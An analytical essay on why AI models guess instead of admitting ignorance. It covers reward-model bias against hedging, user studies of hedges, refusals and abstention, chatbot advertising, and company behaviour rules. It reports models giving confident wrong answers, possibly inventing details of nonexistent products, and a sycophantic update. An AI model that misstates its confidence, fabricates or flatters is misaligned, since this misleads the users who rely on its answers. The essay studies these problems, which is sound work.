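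*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for a bias against doubt at several stages of this process. It studied models from 2023, which are now very old. GPT-3 and Llama 2 models without RLHF expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions with it did the reverse.

The researchers then gave an open-source reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by just the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. None of the openings named a city, so the doubtful ones can't have lost points for being wrong.

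In the human comparisons behind that reward model, the bias was much smaller. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Some of the hedged responses may have been worse for other reasons. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected responses, so raters liked plain statements best.

People take a plain statement as a confident one, so a model can give a false impression of certainty just by leaving out expressions of doubt. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the start of an assistant's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer later. About 90% relied on the assistant whether it answered plainly or claimed certainty, while about 90% chose to look up the answer when it expressed doubt.

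In a longer version of the game, new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got no points for looking the answer up.

| How the assistant behaved in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in the affected rounds | Good decisions in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
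| Sounded sure of five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Sounded unsure of five right answers | 66% | 98% |

Players whose assistant matched its wording to its accuracy throughout made good decisions 97% of the time. Those who got a few overconfident answers still did worse long after the assistant had become reliable, while an assistant that expressed too much doubt early on did no lasting harm. This gives a company a long-term reason to prefer an assistant that hedges. But the players learned of every mistake immediately, which ChatGPT's users rarely do.

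### "I'm not sure, but" in medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedging in a more realistic setting. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from an AI search engine, a fourth had no AI, and everyone could search the web. For two of the AI groups, half of the answers began with a hedge.

| | AI, no hedges | AI, "I'm not sure, but..." | AI, "It's not clear, but..." | No AI |
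|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The wording "I'm not sure, but" raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points but made them less keen to use the system. The impersonal wording didn't make them less keen, but its effect on accuracy was too small to be statistically significant. A company that chose its wording by how many people wanted to use the system again would have no reason to choose "I'm not sure, but", even though it helped people most.

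The AI was right on only four of the eight questions, so almost anything that made people doubt it would have improved their accuracy. The researchers also added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would waste people's time and sometimes lead them to reject a correct answer. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should work better than these did.

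People's views of the AI's competence and honesty hardly changed, but their wish to use it fell modestly, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. A drop in their stated wish to use it doesn't mean they would stop. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, includes first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that they can backfire and advises designers to test them on their own users.

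### Would people rather have a wrong answer?

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving no answer, rather than a hedged one. In February 2026, 599 Americans saw 18 general questions, each with a reply that was correct, false or a refusal ("I'm unable to answer that question"). One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four each. For two of the four groups that saw refusals, the AI added a reason, such as not finding enough relevant information.

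People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. The false answers didn't completely fool them, since they rated those answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

Users seem to be a little more patient with an assistant that explains its refusals. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.4 when there were four, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

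But when people judged the whole system at the end, their ratings of things like trust, usefulness and whether they wanted to use it again didn't differ significantly between the groups. A company that trains on ratings of single replies, such as ChatGPT's thumbs, would teach its model to guess, even though a few refusals might not lower people's ratings of the assistant as a whole.

People with a strong dislike of uncertainty were the exception. They rated the system that never refused to answer 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones.

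Nahar and colleagues also found that refusals didn't make people trust the remaining answers more, and concluded that users don't automatically take caution as a sign of good judgment. The experiment can't really support that conclusion, because refusing didn't make this AI more reliable. Each pair of refusals replaced one correct answer and one false one, so in every group exactly half of the answers the AI did give were false. Participants were right not to think refusals had made it more reliable. They also hadn't asked the questions themselves, so a false answer had no consequences for them.

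### When declining raised trust

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI assistant could gain influence by sometimes withholding advice. In the experiment, 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions. They made a first choice, saw any advice from the AI and could then change their minds. One group got advice every time. The other group had learned that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and twice saw the message "No advice available."

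The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financially skilled | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts, the top 30% of the sample, became more willing to take advice. Willingness fell among the others, but by a small enough amount to be chance. The experts also found the task less tiring when the AI sometimes abstained, presumably because they had less advice to disagree with.

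The study's design may have made abstention look slightly better than it is. On the two decisions where the AI abstained for one group, it told the other group to choose a different good option, even if they had already picked a good one. That needless correction may have annoyed experts. Because the AI abstained at random, the result is about how people feel about an adviser that sometimes gives no advice, whatever the reason. An AI that abstained when it was likely to be wrong might earn more trust, but these participants couldn't have noticed the difference because they never learned whether any advice was right.

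*Learning from AVA* (2026) reports a similar split in interviews with users of AVA, an assistant for policy and development research. One person found it "very useful" even when it said "I don't know". Another warned that if it kept doing so, "I'm just going to go and use Google." One suggestion was for AVA to say that it was still learning about the subject. That sounds friendlier, but it could lead users to expect an answer later when AVA may never have one.

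AVA's users were researchers, who can often use the information that a source doesn't contain an answer. That information is less useful to someone trying to settle an argument with friends. This may be why abstention appeals to experts and annoys other people, but the studies used different tasks and messages, so their results are only roughly comparable.

An assistant that always answers may also make its users less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. Those who could consult an AI were less willing to decline, even when its advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. In one of the studies, 315 participants answered six questions each. If this holds outside the laboratory, a user who would have said "I'm not sure" may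 repeat the assistant's wrong answer to someone else.

Kim's, Nahar's and Wolczynski's experiments each lasted only about 15 or 20 minutes, too short to show whether people stop using an assistant that admits ignorance. OpenAI already tracks daily and weekly return visits, so it could find out by following users for several months after a refusal or a wrong answer.

### Advertisements under the answers

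Until 2026, each additional question from a non-paying user earned OpenAI little and cost it money for computing. Advertising changes this. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, announced ads for adults in the US who use the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. The more expensive plans have no ads.

OpenAI promised in advance that advertisements would be labeled and separate from the answers, wouldn't influence them, and wouldn't appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. It also wrote that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

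The ads started on February 9. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the ads a person has interacted with (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). In late March, OpenAI reported that its measures of consumer trust had not moved. That is mildly reassuring, but the company gave no figures and the test was less than seven weeks old. Trust can take much longer than that to fall, as Google found with poor search ads.

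By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that the ads had reached 89 countries by October and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users in August, so the ads were earning less than $1 a year per user, though many users saw none. A Go subscriber in the US pays $96 a year. For now, OpenAI loses much more money when one subscriber cancels than when one free user asks fewer questions.

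ChatGPT's design gives some support to the promise that its answers are independent of ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate systems for choosing ads and writing replies, so that a failure in the ad system doesn't delay the reply. The ad system turns the conversation into searches and embeddings, then looks for the closest ads, so it needs a cutoff for poor matches, as an online shop does.

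Separate systems prevent an advertiser from rewriting an answer, but a revenue target could still influence how OpenAI trains the next model. Google also kept its ads apart from its search results, yet its search team still came under pressure to increase searches in 2019. OpenAI could also keep a promise not to maximize time spent while pursuing other targets, such as the 5% rise in daily users it wanted in late 2025.

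### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude, would have no advertising. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without ads would discuss possible causes, such as stress or habits. Ads would give the assistant a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale.

Anthropic argued that even separate ads in the chat window give a company an incentive to increase time spent and return visits, although the most helpful conversation may be a short one. It also expected advertising to spread once it became part of a company's revenue targets. This worry is reasonable given the examples of Amazon and Google, but Anthropic, which earns its money from businesses and subscriptions, was criticizing a competitor's new business. It also said that it might change its mind and would explain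 why if it did.

On AA-Omniscience in late 2026, the models best at declining to answer rather than guessing came from Google, which makes most of its money from advertising. If advertising were the main reason assistants guess, we would expect Claude, which has no ads, to guess less than models from companies that depend on them. One test can't settle whether advertising is the main reason, but this one does show that having no ads isn't enough to keep a model from guessing.

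### Asking for a product nobody sells

Advertising is most likely to conflict with admitting that nothing was found when users ask shopping questions. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT where on Amazon to buy an MTM Special Ops watch. Ideally, ChatGPT would say that it can't find the watch there, suggest the maker's own site and perhaps name some similar watches. A labelled ad for a Luminox watch could then appear below the reply. The substitution would be disclosed, and OpenAI could still show the ad.

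An assistant therefore has less reason than a shop to hide that a product is missing. Amazon may lose a sale if a shopper leaves to find an MTM watch elsewhere, while ChatGPT can stay useful by sending the shopper to another store. Telling people that the watch isn't on Amazon may also make them more interested in an alternative, much as a sold-out hotel makes people look at the rooms that are left. An assistant owned by a shop has more reason to hide the gap, because an honest reply could send the customer to a competitor.

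An assistant also can't easily confirm that a product is unavailable. A shop can check its own stock, but a program that searches the web can only report that it found no seller. If the product never existed, the language model may invent a price and features for it.

To test this, a researcher could ask ChatGPT and Amazon's shopping assistant for products that don't exist, products that have been discontinued, and products from brands that choose not to sell through the shop in question. The researcher would also ask for real, available products, to detect an assistant that calls every product unavailable. For each reply, the researcher would record whether it states that the product is unavailable before suggesting another.

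People on ChatGPT's free plan can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day, so researchers could look for the influence of ads by asking the same questions from similar free accounts with and without them. If ChatGPT said more often that it couldn't find a product when ads were off, OpenAI's promise would be in doubt. Finding no difference would suggest that ads don't influence individual answers, but it wouldn't rule out an effect on training, because both kinds of account could be using the same model.

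The question will matter more if assistants make the purchase themselves. Anthropic wrote that it looks forward to Claude handling a purchase or booking from start to finish. A shopper looking at a results page can see from the photograph that the watch is a Luminox, but someone who asked an assistant to order an MTM may discover the substitution only when the parcel arrives. An assistant that buys things should therefore stop and ask when it can't find the exact product.

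### Customers who pay for fewer mistakes

Some commercial pressure favors admitting uncertainty. A company that uses an assistant to answer customers or check contracts bears the consequences of a wrong answer. It is also more likely than a casual user to keep records and notice errors, which makes guessing less profitable for the seller.

The law adds to this. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The ruling gave airlines a good reason to want a chatbot that says "I don't know, please call us". Kim and colleagues mention that in 2023 a lawyer submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer had to answer to the judge, so cases like this put pressure on OpenAI mainly through professional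 customers who want to avoid the same trouble.

Wolczynski's financial experiment offers some support for this. If professionals are like its self-rated experts, an assistant that sometimes gives no advice could suit them better than one that always gives it. But most of the participants were not professionals, and the decisions were hypothetical.

Businesses also want an assistant to get work done. A customer that pays for one to process a thousand invoices won't be happy if it passes 300 of them to a person, even if it is right to be unsure. These customers would pay for an assistant that declines only the few invoices it would get wrong, but that is harder to build than one that is more cautious overall.

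When personal subscribers pay a flat fee, longer conversations earn the company nothing extra and use more computing power, so it has little reason to prolong them. Hagiu and Jullien's theory similarly predicts that charging for access reduces search diversion. But the company also needs subscribers to want to renew, which gives it a reason to favor guessing if the wrong answers go unnoticed.

### The companies' written rules

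OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules that favor admitting ignorance. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The company noted in its 2025 post on hallucinations that, under the Model Spec, expressing uncertainty or asking a question is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Under the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, the model should acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and avoid sounding more or less confident than it is.

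The April 2025 update shows that such a rule can guarantee little. OpenAI released it even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and some testers who knew the document well thought the update felt wrong.

The rules on admitting ignorance have had mixed results too. After publishing the Model Spec, OpenAI released o4-mini, which almost never declined to answer, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which often did. When Claude Fable 5.2 fails to answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, it still gives a wrong answer instead of declining more than half the time.

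This test is an inexact measure of whether Claude follows its constitution. A model that is sure of a wrong date breaks no rule by stating it, but the test doesn't distinguish this from a guess. To separate the two, a tester could ask the model in advance how likely it is to be right, then check whether it states as fact the answers it rated as doubtful.
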